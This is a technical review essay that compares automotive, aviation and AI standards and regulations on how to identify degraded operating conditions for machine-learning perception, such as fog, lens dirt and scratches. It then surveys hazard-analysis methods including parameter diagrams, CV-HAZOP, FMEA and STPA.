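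Clause 7 of the standard covers much of this discovery work. It directs engineers to identify and evaluate potential functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, with separate subsections on planning algorithms, sensors and actuators, and foreseeable misuse. Engineers then estimate whether the system's response to the triggering conditions is acceptable.

ISO 21448 requires developers to analyse triggering conditions, as Wan (2025) points out in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*. It therefore goes further than AMLAS, which requires developers to produce robustness requirements but not to search for such conditions.

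ISO gives more space to examples of how to search than to the duty to search. Clause 7 takes up about seven pages, roughly one of them on sensors and actuators, while Annex B, which gives guidance on analysing scenarios and systems, runs to 30. In the 2021 draft, the annex has four parts, which give an engineer several possible starting points: a method for deriving misuse scenarios, an example of how to construct scenario factors, examples of safety analyses adapted to find triggering conditions, and the use of STPA, a hazard analysis that covers unsafe control actions as well as broken parts.

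All four annexes of the published standard are "informative", ISO's term for material that helps the reader but imposes no requirements. An engineer may therefore use STPA, adapt another analysis from Annex B or choose something else.

ISO 21448 gives some help with identifying conditions, so the York claim is too strong if it means that the standard gives none. The claim is easier to defend if it means that the standard does not give developers everything they need to write a robustness requirement, since a list of triggering conditions leaves out the fog and dirt that the detector can handle.

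*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the 2019 predecessor more favourably. It reports that the earlier document explicitly allows for unknown situations absent from the training data and provides a methodological framework for reducing them and their impact on safety. This does not quite contradict Shahbeigi and colleagues, because a framework for reducing unknown situations can require a team to analyse, test and monitor without explaining how to identify a particular condition.

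ISO 21448 has a second way of dealing with conditions that remain unknown. Engineers set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk and later evaluate the risk from unknown scenarios. The 2021 draft gives the example of one accident per a given number of kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. A team can in principle meet the criterion with an incomplete list of conditions, so the standard does not depend on finding the "full range" that Shahbeigi and colleagues refer to.

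### What later reviews found

Wan's thesis, completed at the Technical University of Munich in November 2025, supports a version of the York claim. More than three years after ISO published the standard, Wan writes that "no mature methodology exists to systematically identify triggering conditions". Wan proposes an ontology, a structured vocabulary that links driving scenarios, functional insufficiencies and hazardous manoeuvres. A software tool uses those links to generate triggering conditions automatically.

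This statement comes from a master's thesis and, like the sentence in the York paper, explains why the author's own tool is needed. The thesis is still useful evidence because it comes from outside York, concerns ISO 21448 specifically, and had a supervisor from Mercedes-Benz. The word "mature" matters because Wan built on existing ontologies and was not the first to propose a method.

Patel and colleagues give a better idea of which methods were available. They reviewed 51 papers on the safety of the intended functionality, published between 2018 and 2023 and selected from 1,014 search results. The methods for finding hazards include variants of STPA and models based on Bayesian networks, which represent how conditions and failures affect each other's probabilities. Many had been tried only in narrow settings. A method that combined safety analysis with simulation was tried on a single emergency-braking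 use case, and a study of fog covered no other weather. One Bayesian method modelled a single scene, without changes over time, and relied on experts and real-world data that may not be available for every driving scenario.

Patel and colleagues add that reliance on expert knowledge makes results vary, which limits how widely a method applies. Their review covers the whole field and was not designed to test whether methods for finding triggering conditions work. It still fits Wan's wording better than the York wording. By 2023, researchers had proposed many methods but had rarely shown that one worked beyond the case they developed it for.

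### A guarantee that depends on assumptions

The remaining source, *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving* (Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann, 2017), addresses the more basic problem of how to argue that a car with learned perception is safe. A highly automated car cannot simply switch itself off when something breaks. It has to interpret the driving situation, including the environmental conditions, and avoid critical situations in all possible circumstances.

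Their argument is structured as a contract. The guarantees are the safety requirements that the ML function must fulfil, and the assumptions are the conditions under which it must fulfil them. For the pedestrian detector at the crossing, a guarantee might be detection from 50 metres, and the assumptions might include a minimum visibility and a maximum amount of dirt on the lens. The safety case has to show that the guarantees hold whenever the assumptions do.

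Under the contract, the detector must cope with any degraded condition that the assumptions allow. Some other part of the car has to respond to the conditions they exclude, perhaps by slowing down. This is similar to the later York definition of a robustness requirement.

Conditions that nobody considered are harder to classify as inside or outside the guarantee. If the assumptions don't mention scratches, one engineer may conclude that the guarantee applies however badly scratched the lens is, while another may think that everyone took an undamaged lens for granted. The engineers can't settle this from the contract, because it organises conditions they already know about and provides no method for finding others.

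In later work, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), including Hawkins, reported that there was not yet a consensus on how to demonstrate the performance of such algorithms. Burton writes in a blog post for York, *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning*, that a perfect assurance argument will never be possible during design. Burton therefore wants continuous monitoring in the field to detect weaknesses in the trained function and reveal where the assumptions about the environment were wrong. Such monitoring could identify a missing condition, but only after the car is on the road.

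The York criticism of the 2017 paper is probably accurate, but demanding for a 12-page conference paper written before any of the other frameworks existed. York also has close ties to the 2017 paper, since Gauerhof later wrote the crossing study with Hawkins and Burton had a York affiliation by 2019.

### Whether the method is missing on purpose

A defender of these frameworks can reply that the method was left open deliberately. Much safety guidance is goal-based, meaning it sets out what developers must show and lets them choose how to show it, provided that they justify the choice. SASWG's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), from a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, explicitly avoids tying its guidance to any development approach or structure of safety argument. It occasionally uses words like "appropriate" and "suitable" so that the guidance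 can apply widely, and the group expects users to describe and justify how they interpret them.

AMLAS also leaves developers to identify degraded conditions, for good reason. Its examples include a cancer-screening system that reads X-ray images and a model that predicts life expectancy in liver failure. For the liver model, the developer specifies a range of levels for bilirubin, which is measured with a blood test. A list of lens defects would be useless for that model, and a search procedure designed for cameras might be too. Prescribed lists also go out of date when sensors change, and a team that has completed an official list may feel less need to look further.

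These reasons are weaker for ISO 21448. It covers only road vehicles, and mainly functions that depend on complex sensors and processing, so ISO could set a minimum procedure for camera-based perception without creating difficulties in other settings, such as hospitals. ISO might still prefer not to, because Patel and colleagues found so few broadly tested methods, and requiring an immature method could do more harm than requiring none.

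Leaving the method open makes the justification difficult to assess. One developer of a stop-sign detector could submit the six features from Paterson and colleagues, with the minutes of a meeting at which experts approved them. Another could submit the 22 camera factors from Shahbeigi and colleagues, with similar minutes. Both would have given a justification. Whether an assessor noticed that neither list contains snow would depend on the assessor's own experience, because AMLAS does not specify how thorough the search should be.

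Shahbeigi and Hawkins make this criticism of both AMLAS and SACE in their survey. The criticism is hard to reconcile with the introduction to SACE, which is addressed partly to safety assessors who want to know the criteria for judging whether assurance activities are sufficient. SACE gives assessors some points to check, such as whether each element of the model has an appropriate level of detail, but they have to decide what "appropriate" means.

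Assessors can ask for field data, compare the list of degraded conditions with published ones, or bring in experts who had no part in writing it. Under ISO 21448 they can also check the remaining risk against the acceptance criterion. These steps make a poor list easier to detect, but two competent assessors could still reach different verdicts on the same list.

Shahbeigi and colleagues' solution would not remove the problem either. Their camera factors come from an earlier list that engineers compiled from practical experience and by consulting experts. That list leaves out unusual cases, such as reflections that produce ghost images. An assessor would have to ask why it is sufficient, as with the stop-sign table.

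The objection is a convincing reason to let developers choose their own method, but a less convincing reason not to require one. A framework could leave the choice open and still require developers to name their search method, record the conditions they rejected and explain why they stopped searching. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), which presents a methodology for safety assurance, partly does this. In its example of a track detector, developers define the conditions the detector must be robust to, including dust, droplets and lens defects, and decide how much robustness is enough. They also need a strategy for identifying new conditions that could degrade performance.

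If the developers of the stop-sign detector had kept such a record, an assessor could at least tell whether they had considered snow and ruled it out or had never thought of it.

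## What other standards and laws say about identifying conditions

Shahbeigi and colleagues make their claim about "existing frameworks" in general, but they cite only AMLAS, ISO 21448 and the 2017 paper. The claim is wrong if any other framework gives developers a workable way to find degraded conditions. Other road-vehicle documents are the most likely to contain such a method, because they can be written for particular sensors and roads. Aviation guidance and general AI law also call for robustness, but they have less reason to discuss cameras in detail.

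### ISO/PAS 8800 and the input space

The document closest in subject to the York paper is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles and focuses on machine learning. ISO published the first edition in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which it can publish sooner than a full international standard. ISO already lists it for revision.

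In the introduction to the August 2024 draft, ISO explains that AI has too many uses in vehicles, and the state of the art changes too quickly, for it to set detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk. It concentrates instead on principles that help developers build a safety argument for their own project. ISO thus states that the openness is deliberate, whereas readers of AMLAS have to infer this.

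The draft addresses degraded conditions through the input space, the range of inputs that an AI system may receive. It spends about a page on refining the definition of that range, compared with about six pages on the safety analysis of datasets. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO recommends that developers derive safety requirements from sources including the input space definition, safety analyses of the AI system, and insufficiencies found during operation. An engineer who left dirty lenses out of the first definition could therefore still add them after an analysis or a report from the road. However, the recommendation doesn't give engineers a method for working through the possible causes of a bad image.

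ISO leaves hazard analysis to the teams that apply ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to the whole vehicle. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) points out that the AI work begins only after those teams have analysed the system and written its requirements. The paper also argues that any system in an open environment needs a carefully defined input space, whether or not it uses AI. Fog, for example, would also affect hand-written lane-detection software. This is a good reason to put the search for degraded conditions in a vehicle-level standard. But ISO 21448 offers its search methods only as optional guidance, so a carmaker referred to it still has to choose its own method.

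*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* identifies a similar problem with numerical targets. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already turned the vehicle's risk limit into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that they have not done this for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in some conditions but need a driver who can take over.

### A Japanese framework based on sensor physics

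The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA) has published something much closer to what the York paper identifies as missing. Its *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (March 2026) is a voluntary guideline for evaluating cars at Level 3 and above. JAMA added an annex of scenarios for impaired sensors to an earlier version in December 2021, more than three years before the York paper.

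JAMA uses the term "perception disturbance" for anything that stops a car's sensors from correctly detecting or recognising the surroundings. The cause may be in the sensor (such as defective pixels), elsewhere in the car (such as a cracked windscreen) or outside it (such as fog), so engineers don't have to decide which vehicle standard applies to a condition before they list it.

JAMA objects to two common ways of showing that testing has covered enough. The first is to drive a very long distance. JAMA cites an estimate of about 11 billion miles for 95% confidence, and adds that even long distances don't guarantee that the car has encountered every relevant factor. The second is to build a database of scenarios from recorded traffic and accidents. Its coverage depends on how much data people have collected, and public recordings often lack information about why a sensor made a mistake.

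JAMA starts instead from how each sensor works. Engineers list what can affect a camera, radar or lidar, and check it against the physical ways that sensor's signal can go wrong. JAMA says this approach can produce a "finite" and "systematically comprehensive" set of scenarios. Shahbeigi and colleagues say that frameworks lack a "tractable, systematic way" to find the full range of conditions, which is almost exactly what JAMA claims to provide.

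The resulting list for cameras is much longer than either York list. It includes snow on the sensor, in the air and over the edge of the road, none of which appears in the York lists. It also includes reflections of the dashboard in the windscreen, a yellowed lens, a wiper crossing the picture and a transparent plastic bag blowing past.

JAMA also has rules to keep the task manageable. Engineers divide each factor until they reach a property that matters to the sensor, such as colour or material. If several factors disturb the sensor in the same physical way, engineers may test a representative one, as long as it is at least as severe as anything they expect in the ODD. They leave out combinations of factors whose effects don't amplify each other. They use legal limits or statistics to decide how severe the tested conditions should be. JAMA gives the example of roads that close when visibility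 falls below 50 metres, which is a reason not to test in thicker fog.

This is a procedure for finding degraded conditions, so the York claim is too strong if "existing frameworks" includes industry guidelines. But it doesn't produce a requirement on an ML component. JAMA evaluates the whole vehicle, including the software that combines its sensors, and expects the car to avoid collisions at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. A car whose camera is useless in fog could pass because its radar detects the obstacle. The team that builds the pedestrian detector would still have to decide how well the detector must work in fog.

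Testing one factor for each physical effect is also riskier with a learned model. Mud and dead insects can both block light, but a detector trained on thousands of images obscured by mud may cope with mud and fail with insects. JAMA partly accounts for the influence of training, because its camera analysis includes missing training data as one reason the software may fail to classify an object.

There is also little evidence that the list is complete. JAMA checked its traffic scenarios, such as another car cutting in, against accident data from Germany, the United States and Japan, but the annex reporting this check does not cover perception disturbances. Those would be harder to check because, as JAMA says, public driving data often lack the causes of perception errors. The evaluation also covers only events that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. JAMA wants developers to collect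 unforeseen events and use them to improve the system later.

Elsewhere in their paper, Shahbeigi and colleagues make the narrower claim that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first approach to combine a list of camera noise factors with situation coverage to derive robustness requirements. JAMA's framework doesn't contradict that claim.

### The international version in ISO 34502

ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, takes a similar approach in its guidance on evaluating automated driving with test scenarios. One annex covers an approach based on physics principles, and another, 21 pages long, covers critical scenarios related to perception. ISO lists the first edition, from November 2022, as the published version.

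ISO 34502 is relevant to the criticism of ISO 21448 because developers who use ISO 34502 must apply both standards. According to ISO, one part of ISO 34502 adds detail to Clause 7 of ISO 21448 by identifying reasonably foreseeable risk factors that may lead to hazardous scenarios. A developer with both standards therefore has more help than the York sentence suggests, but can still ignore the physics-based approach because both annexes are informative.

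ISO 34502 is also narrower than the Japanese framework. It covers only limited-access highways, which rules out the pedestrian crossing in the York example, while JAMA extended its traffic scenarios to general roads in 2023. Engineers analysing scenarios under ISO 34502 consider only general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view. They do not consider the difficulty a machine-learning algorithm may have in classifying an object, or random hardware faults in sensors. ISO leaves both to analyses of the particular system under ISO 21448 and ISO 26262.

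ISO keeps the analysis mostly independent of any one company's software so that other companies and regulators can reuse it for similar roads. But a robustness requirement for a learned detector has to address that detector's errors, so the developer still has to test each condition on its own model to find out whether it matters.

Cybersecurity is outside the scope of ISO 34502, but ISO uses stickers on traffic signs as an example of a problem that several teams share. The security team identifies the attack under ISO/SAE 21434, and the engineers who analyse the scenarios and the system then evaluate whether the system is robust to it. A team that relies on ISO 34502 therefore has a reason to test a malicious sticker if the security team has identified that attack.

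ISO also mentions criteria for ending tests. For example, a developer might require a given number of hours of test operation without critical hazardous behaviour. The developer can use this criterion to decide when to stop testing, but not to check whether the list of conditions is complete. If nobody drove with road salt on the lens during those hours, the test provides no evidence about how the system performs in that condition.

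### Taxonomies and prompts

ISO 34503, published in 2023, and BSI PAS 1883, a British specification from 2020, set out standard ways to describe an ODD. Both divide it into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as other traffic. The environmental conditions include rain, snow, fog, smoke and light, so a team that had worked through either document would have come across snow.

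These taxonomies help less with problems in the car itself, such as a scratched lens or a loose mounting. JAMA, which takes its definition of an operational domain from ISO 34503, objects to relying on lists of environmental conditions for a different reason: a word like "rain" may be enough for a person, but engineers need to know its physical effects, such as a weaker sensor signal or less grip. A team can list "rain" in its ODD without considering drops on the lens.

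The third edition of UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, was published in 2023. It requires a safety case and gives developers long lists of topics to address in it, including the ODD, sensing and machine learning. Philip Koopman, the standard's principal author, has called them "#DidYouThinkofThat?" lists. Some topics are compulsory and others are recommended.

Reviewers using AMLAS can easily overlook a condition that nobody has mentioned, and prompts help with this weakness. If a prompt mentions sensor contamination, the team has to address it or explain why it doesn't apply. But people can only write prompts about problems they already know of, so a team that has answered every prompt may still have missed a condition.

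*Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* included a direct robustness objective in SCSC-153B, the edition before Version 4 (Safety Critical Systems Club, 2022): "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated." The working group had reworded the objective to also suit reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards rather than from a fixed set of examples. Like AMLAS, the objective defines robustness relative to training.

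Developers must provide evidence that they have met each objective, or argue that their application needs only superficial treatment of it. The group suggests approaches for each objective, but only to show that developers can satisfy at least part of it. The group also admits that the objectives have a stronger basis in theory than in practice. A developer could apply the objective on inconsistent inputs to fog and rain and never consider a scratched lens, because the objective does not specify which inputs to consider.

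### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper covers applications that assist people or work alongside them. EASA asks applicants to define the parameters of the ODD for the machine-learning part of the system and to verify that the trained model is robust in adverse conditions. Applicants decide which parameters belong in the ODD.

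The concept paper is guidance rather than law. In November 2025 EASA took a first step towards rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

Experts traditionally write an ODD by hand, early in a project. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) says that for complex systems the result is often incomplete, which conflicts with many industries' certification requirements. The paper distinguishes an ODD's parameters and their ranges from the relationships between the parameters. An aircraft's altitude range may be easy to state, but its landing speed depends on the weather and visibility, and relationships involving weather can be almost impossible to define in advance. Experts could therefore list all the right conditions and still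 be wrong about which ones occur together.

Christensen and colleagues propose deriving the ODD from recorded data instead. Like the York group, they describe a gap that their own method would fill. But they work at the German Aerospace Center and test the method on an aviation case, so they give the York group some independent support. Their method could reveal relationships that experts miss. It is less useful for conditions that nobody measured, such as dirt on a camera that the records don't mention.

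Pai found in 2025 that the available aviation guidance did not explain how to derive a learned component's performance requirements from an aircraft's safety objectives, or which metrics to use and what values to require. Aviation engineers thus had no settled way to write these requirements, let alone to identify the conditions in which they must hold.

The industry's own standard for systems that include machine learning was not finished either when Pai wrote. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have been developing it jointly under the numbers ARP6983 and ED-324.

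Aviation's approach to software errors could help. As Pai explains, engineers develop conventional aircraft software through a process that aims to find and correct errors, and the process is more rigorous when a failure would be more serious. They don't set a failure rate for the software. Regulators could treat a missing operating condition as this kind of error. They could then require a more thorough search for conditions when a system might cause a crash than when it gives pilots an extra warning.

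### The EU AI Act and general AI standards

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be robust. Under Article 15, they must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" that may occur in the system or its environment. Developers may achieve this through technical redundancy, such as backup plans. The article doesn't list degraded operating conditions or explain how to identify them.

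Articles 9 and 13 come closer to doing so. Article 9 requires providers to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to mention any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect its expected accuracy or robustness. If a camera-based system works badly in fog, its instructions would almost certainly have to mention fog. But the Act gives no method for deciding what is foreseeable.

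These articles don't apply directly to most cars and aircraft, which the Act leaves to existing vehicle and aviation law. The Act does require the European Commission to take the AI requirements into account when it makes new rules under that law. Dirt on a camera can also degrade a facial recognition system that identifies people at a distance, and such a system can be high-risk under the Act itself.

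Lawmakers expected technical standards to supply the detail. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been drafting one on accuracy and robustness. Once the EU has recognised such a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The drafting ran late, which is partly why the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems.

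The ISO/IEC 24029 series mainly covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, from 2021, gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. It defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which no finite list of conditions could cover. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, which can prove that a network has some property for every input in a defined set. For example, a developer might prove that a small change in brightness never alters a network's answer, but someone must first decide that brightness matters and how large a change to consider.

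The *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023, uses a more achievable definition, in which a system maintains its performance "under a variety of circumstances". The framework is voluntary and applies to AI systems of any kind. It recommends that organisations document how far a system's results generalise beyond the conditions in which its developers built it. This could help a buyer find out whether anyone has tried a detector in fog, but the framework does not list conditions to check.

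### How the documents compare

The table compares these documents with the three that the York paper cites. A dash means the text was still in draft in 2025.

| Document | Requires robustness? | Lists conditions? | Procedure for finding them? | Rule for when to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS (2021) | Yes | A few examples | No, only general advice | No |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Yes, by reducing risk from triggering conditions | Examples | Optional methods | For remaining risk, not for the list |
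| Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann (2017) | Yes, within stated assumptions | No | No | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Yes, through requirements for each project | Left to the project | Partial: inputs to use | No fixed rule |
| JAMA framework (2026) | Yes, for the whole vehicle | Yes, in detail | Yes | Partial: limits on detail and range |
| ISO 34502 (2022) | Yes, for the whole system on highways | Yes, in an optional annex | Yes, in an optional annex | For testing, not for the list |
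| ISO 34503 (2023) and PAS 1883 (2020) | No | Yes, mainly outside the vehicle | No | No |
| UL 4600 (2023) | Yes, through the safety case | Yes, as prompts | Prompts only | No |
| SCSC-153B (2022) | Yes | Not in the objective | Not in the objective | No |
| EASA concept paper (2024) | Yes | Left to the applicant | Left to the applicant | No fixed rule |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | – | – | – | – |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 (2024) | Yes, for high-risk systems | No | No | No |
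| European standards for the AI Act | – | – | – | – |
| ISO/IEC 24029 (2021 and 2023) | No, covers assessment | No | No | No |
| NIST framework (2023) | Voluntary | No | No | No |

Most of the documents call for robustness, but far fewer list the degraded operating conditions, and fewer still give a procedure for identifying them. None has a rule that would let a team show its list is complete. The closest is the word "foreseeable", which appears in the AI Act, ISO 34502 and the Japanese framework. Under that wording, a team is excused for missing conditions nobody could have expected, but the team and its assessor may disagree about which conditions those were.

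The documents with the most legal force tend to have the least detail. The AI Act is binding but does not mention fog, for example, while the fullest procedure is in a voluntary industry guideline. Many of the methods in ISO 21448 and ISO 34502 are also only in optional annexes. An assessor who thinks a developer searched badly for degraded conditions can cite the duty to consider foreseeable conditions, but will find it hard to insist on a particular search method.

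The Japanese framework weakens the York claim most, because it has a systematic procedure and produces a finite list. ISO 34502 also weakens it, at least for highways. ISO 34503, PAS 1883 and UL 4600 weaken it only slightly, because they give developers conditions to consider but no method for finding others. The claim is more convincing for AI outside road vehicles. A team building a delivery robot could use much of the Japanese list for its camera, but developers of a model that predicts life expectancy in liver failure would find nothing comparable in any of these documents.

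## Methods for listing degraded conditions

Engineers had methods for listing what can go wrong with a machine long before carmakers used neural networks. Most come from manufacturing and the process industries, and a team can adapt them to a camera whether or not a standard requires it. The team works through a fixed series of questions, so an assessor can check that the team answered every one. The answers still come from people, who may not know about a condition or may not think of it.

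The methods differ mainly in whether the team starts with the camera's parts, the path of the light, the car's decisions, the surroundings or recorded data. That starting point largely determines which conditions the team will overlook.

### Parameter diagrams

Reliability engineers use a parameter diagram to separate what a device should do from everything that disturbs it. For a forward-facing camera, the team draws a box with light from the road going in and an image coming out. It then lists the noise factors, the unwanted influences that make the image differ from the ideal one, under five standard headings:

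- **Piece-to-piece variation:** differences between cameras of the same model, such as a lens that the factory fitted slightly out of line with the sensor.
- **Change over time:** ageing electronics, or a mounting that vibration has loosened.
- **Usage:** scratches, or dirt that builds up as people drive and maintain the car.
- **Environment:** outside conditions, such as low light or extreme temperature.
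- **System interaction:** effects of the rest of the car, such as a curved windscreen or an unstable power supply.

Finally, the team records which part of the output each factor changes. In *A Framework to Analyze Noise Factors of Automotive Perception Sensors*, Chan, Dhadyalla and Donzella (2020) did this for lidar and found 16 factors. For example, worn mechanical parts change the direction of the laser beam, and ageing circuits affect the strength and timing of the returning light.

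*Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection* (Li, Chan et al., 2022) applies the same framework to car cameras and identifies 30 factors. For a camera, the outputs are frame rate, dropped frames, pixel intensity and pixel position. One entry might be a loose mounting, which belongs under change over time and shifts the position of pixels. Another might be high dark current, a signal that the sensor produces without light. It varies between cameras and alters pixel intensity. Testers can use the recorded effects to work out how to alter a clean image to imitate each factor.

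Both groups also tested how their factors affect perception. Chan and colleagues took one lidar scan of a street and simulated heavy rain, then a blockage of five of the sensor's 32 lasers, then both together. With either problem alone, a clustering program still found groups of points where most of the vehicles were, although the shapes were distorted. With both, most of the vehicles disappeared or became unrecognisable, even at 5 to 10 metres. They chose the rain rate and the blocked lasers to have the greatest effect on that scan, so the result shows that this dangerous failure can happen, but not how often it does.

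Li and colleagues chose obstruction and windscreen distortion, which they describe as independent of each other and always present. They added each to camera data, separately and then together, and ran neural-network object detection on the data. The combined loss of performance was not simply the sum of the separate losses, so a team cannot test the 30 factors one at a time and add up the results. Wolf (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis of AI Based Algorithms for Autonomous Driving*, found that optical flaws in the windscreen can significantly worsen a vision model's performance, and found evidence that the existing optical requirements for driver-assistance systems are insufficient.

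Only the five headings of a parameter diagram are systematic, and experts have to supply everything under them. The headings are so broad that an engineer can fill in all five and still omit major factors. The lidar table has one entry for weather, covering rain, snow and fog. The York camera table, which Shahbeigi and colleagues built on the list of 30 factors, uses the same headings but has no entry for weather.

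The headings also overlap. Chan and colleagues list mud on the lens under "environment", while Shahbeigi and colleagues list obstructions under "usage". The overlap is harmless if one person fills in the whole diagram, but if two people divide the headings between them, each may omit the mud because they expect the other to list it.

### Guide words

Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), which chemical engineers developed for their plants, breaks the task into smaller questions. The team combines each property of each part of a system with guide words such as "no", "more" and "other than". In a chemical plant, combining "more" with "pressure" might lead someone to think of a burst pipe.

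In 2015, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, in *CV-HAZOP*, applied the method to computer vision. They preferred it to failure mode analysis and fault trees because it works for systems about which little is known at the start, and because the guide words stimulate the imagination. Their procedure had five steps:

1. They modelled vision as a flow of information. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, interacts with objects and reaches a camera, which sends data to an algorithm.
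2. They divided the model into seven locations. The camera counts as two, one for its optics and mechanics and one for its electronics. Single objects and groups of objects are also separate.
3. They gave each location a set of parameters, 52 in total. Those for the medium include its transparency and the particles in it.
4. They chose 17 guide words, seven of them standard and ten added or adapted to cover space and time, such as "close" and "faster".
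5. They went through every combination of parameter and guide word, and wrote down what it could mean, what would follow and how that could harm the system's performance.

Multiplying 52 by 17 gives 884 combinations. Some had no sensible meaning and others had several, and the final list has 947 entries. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that the work took nine experts a year. At least three authors covered each location and compared their results. *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (Zendel, 2023) reports that the list has since grown to more than 1,000 entries.

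For example, applying "less" to a forward-facing camera's exposure time gives an underexposed image in which details disappear. Applying "where else" to the aperture gives a ghost image, in which light bouncing between lens elements projects the outline of the aperture into the picture. The software may mistake this outline for an object. The 30 camera noise factors leave out problems of this type as corner cases. An engineer who has to write something next to "where else" is more likely to think of ghost images than one working from the heading "environment".

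The questions can also be very basic. The first entry in the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* pairs "no" with the number of light sources, which means total darkness. The entry is still useful because the sensor's thermal noise can produce a false input when there is no light.

Zendel and colleagues attribute each hazard to the location where it first occurs. That convention would help a team decide whether low sun, glare and a saturated sensor are one condition or three, since all of them start with the light source.

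However, many of the entries are not degraded conditions. The list includes surfaces without texture and similar objects in a regular pattern, such as a row of identical posts. A working camera records both clearly, but the algorithm still has trouble with them. A team writing a robustness requirement would have to filter these out or cover them elsewhere.

### Testing the checklist on images

Zendel and colleagues checked their list on stereo vision, in which software compares the images from two cameras to work out distances. Six experts first went through the 947 entries. They judged 552 irrelevant to the task and could not decide on 106 from the images alone, which left 289.

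The experts then looked for those 289 hazards in three public datasets. They found 34 in the first and 57 in the second, which both contain mainly indoor scenes, and 76 in KITTI, a set of road scenes. These counts add up to 167, so at least 122 hazards were missing from all three datasets. Many of the missing hazards involved the medium, the sensor or several light sources at once.

The group also ran six stereo algorithms on the images. In each dataset, every algorithm had a higher error rate in the areas the experts had marked as hazardous than in the image as a whole, by a factor of 1.05 to 2.23. Boxes of the same size in random positions had about the same error as the whole image, so the difference did not come from looking at small patches. The results for KITTI are the least reliable because the correct distance was known for fewer than half of the pixels. A later study, *Analyzing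 Computer Vision Data* (Zendel et al., 2017), used five datasets and nine algorithms and again found that images with hazards tended to be the difficult ones.

This is good evidence that the entries describe real difficulties, and few other lists have been through a comparable check. It is weak evidence that the list is thorough, because the experts marked only hazards already on it. Most of the hazards they found were overexposure, underexposure, lack of texture or objects hiding each other, so the test covered little fog or lens damage. A more informative check would start with the images on which the algorithms failed and count the failures that no entry explains.

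### Failure modes

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team lists a device's components and the ways each one can fail. It then traces each failure to its effect on the whole system, and usually rates how severe the failure is, how likely it is, and how easily the system would detect it.

For a camera, the component might be the lens and the failure mode might be condensation. The effect is a blurred patch in which the detector misses a pedestrian, and a possible countermeasure is a heater. The same analysis might also cover dead pixels on the image sensor. Engineers have analyzed vehicle cameras this way and then fed simulated faulty images to object detectors to see which failures affect detection most.

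The method is systematic because a camera has a finite number of parts, and the team can work through them from the front glass to the data cable. The method is therefore well suited to conditions inside the camera. Experts still have to know how each part fails, and a new type of coating or sensor may fail in ways that nobody has seen yet.

FMEA is much weaker at identifying conditions outside the camera. Fog and low sun don't break anything, so there is no component to list them under. A team can work around this by treating the windscreen and the air in front of the car as components, but then it needs another method for listing what can happen to the air. FMEA also usually considers one failure at a time, so a team could list a cracked lens and moisture separately but easily miss moisture entering through the crack.

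The learned model does not fit well either, because its parts are millions of numerical weights, and no engineer can say how an individual weight "fails" when the detector misses a person in a dirty image.

### Control loops

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts with the car's decisions. The team states the accident it wants to prevent and draws the system's control loops. In the crossing example, the driving software controls the brakes and receives images of the road from the camera.

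The team then considers how a command can be unsafe. The software may fail to give it, give it when it should not, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late. For example, the software may not brake while a pedestrian is on the crossing, or may brake a second late. The team looks for causes of each unsafe command, including wrong or missing sensor data.

One entry for a forward-facing camera might be spray from a passing lorry that covers the windscreen just as a pedestrian steps out, so that the software treats the crossing as clear. Another might be frames that arrive late because a processor is overloaded. The York camera table omits such timing problems, but delayed information is one of the standard causes in STPA.

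STPA can therefore find conditions in which every component works as designed, and it connects each condition to a hazard, which would help a team decide which conditions deserve a written requirement. STPA lacks detail about optics, however. It leads the team to conclude that the camera's information may be wrong, but the team must use its own knowledge to list the reasons. A control engineer who knows little about lenses might write only "camera image degraded", which is correct but of no use to a tester.

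### Following the light

The Japanese carmakers' framework derives its list of conditions from the physics of each sensor. Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, use a simpler version of the same idea. Their study, which the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute carried out for NHTSA, covers cameras, radar and lidar. It sorts degradations by where they affect the signal on its way to the sensor:

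- the object itself, which may be partly hidden or blend into the background
- the air, which may contain rain, fog or dust
- the outer surface in front of the sensor, which may have mud or insects on it
- the sensor and its cover, which may be scratched, misaligned or old
- interference from other sources, such as sunlight shining into the camera

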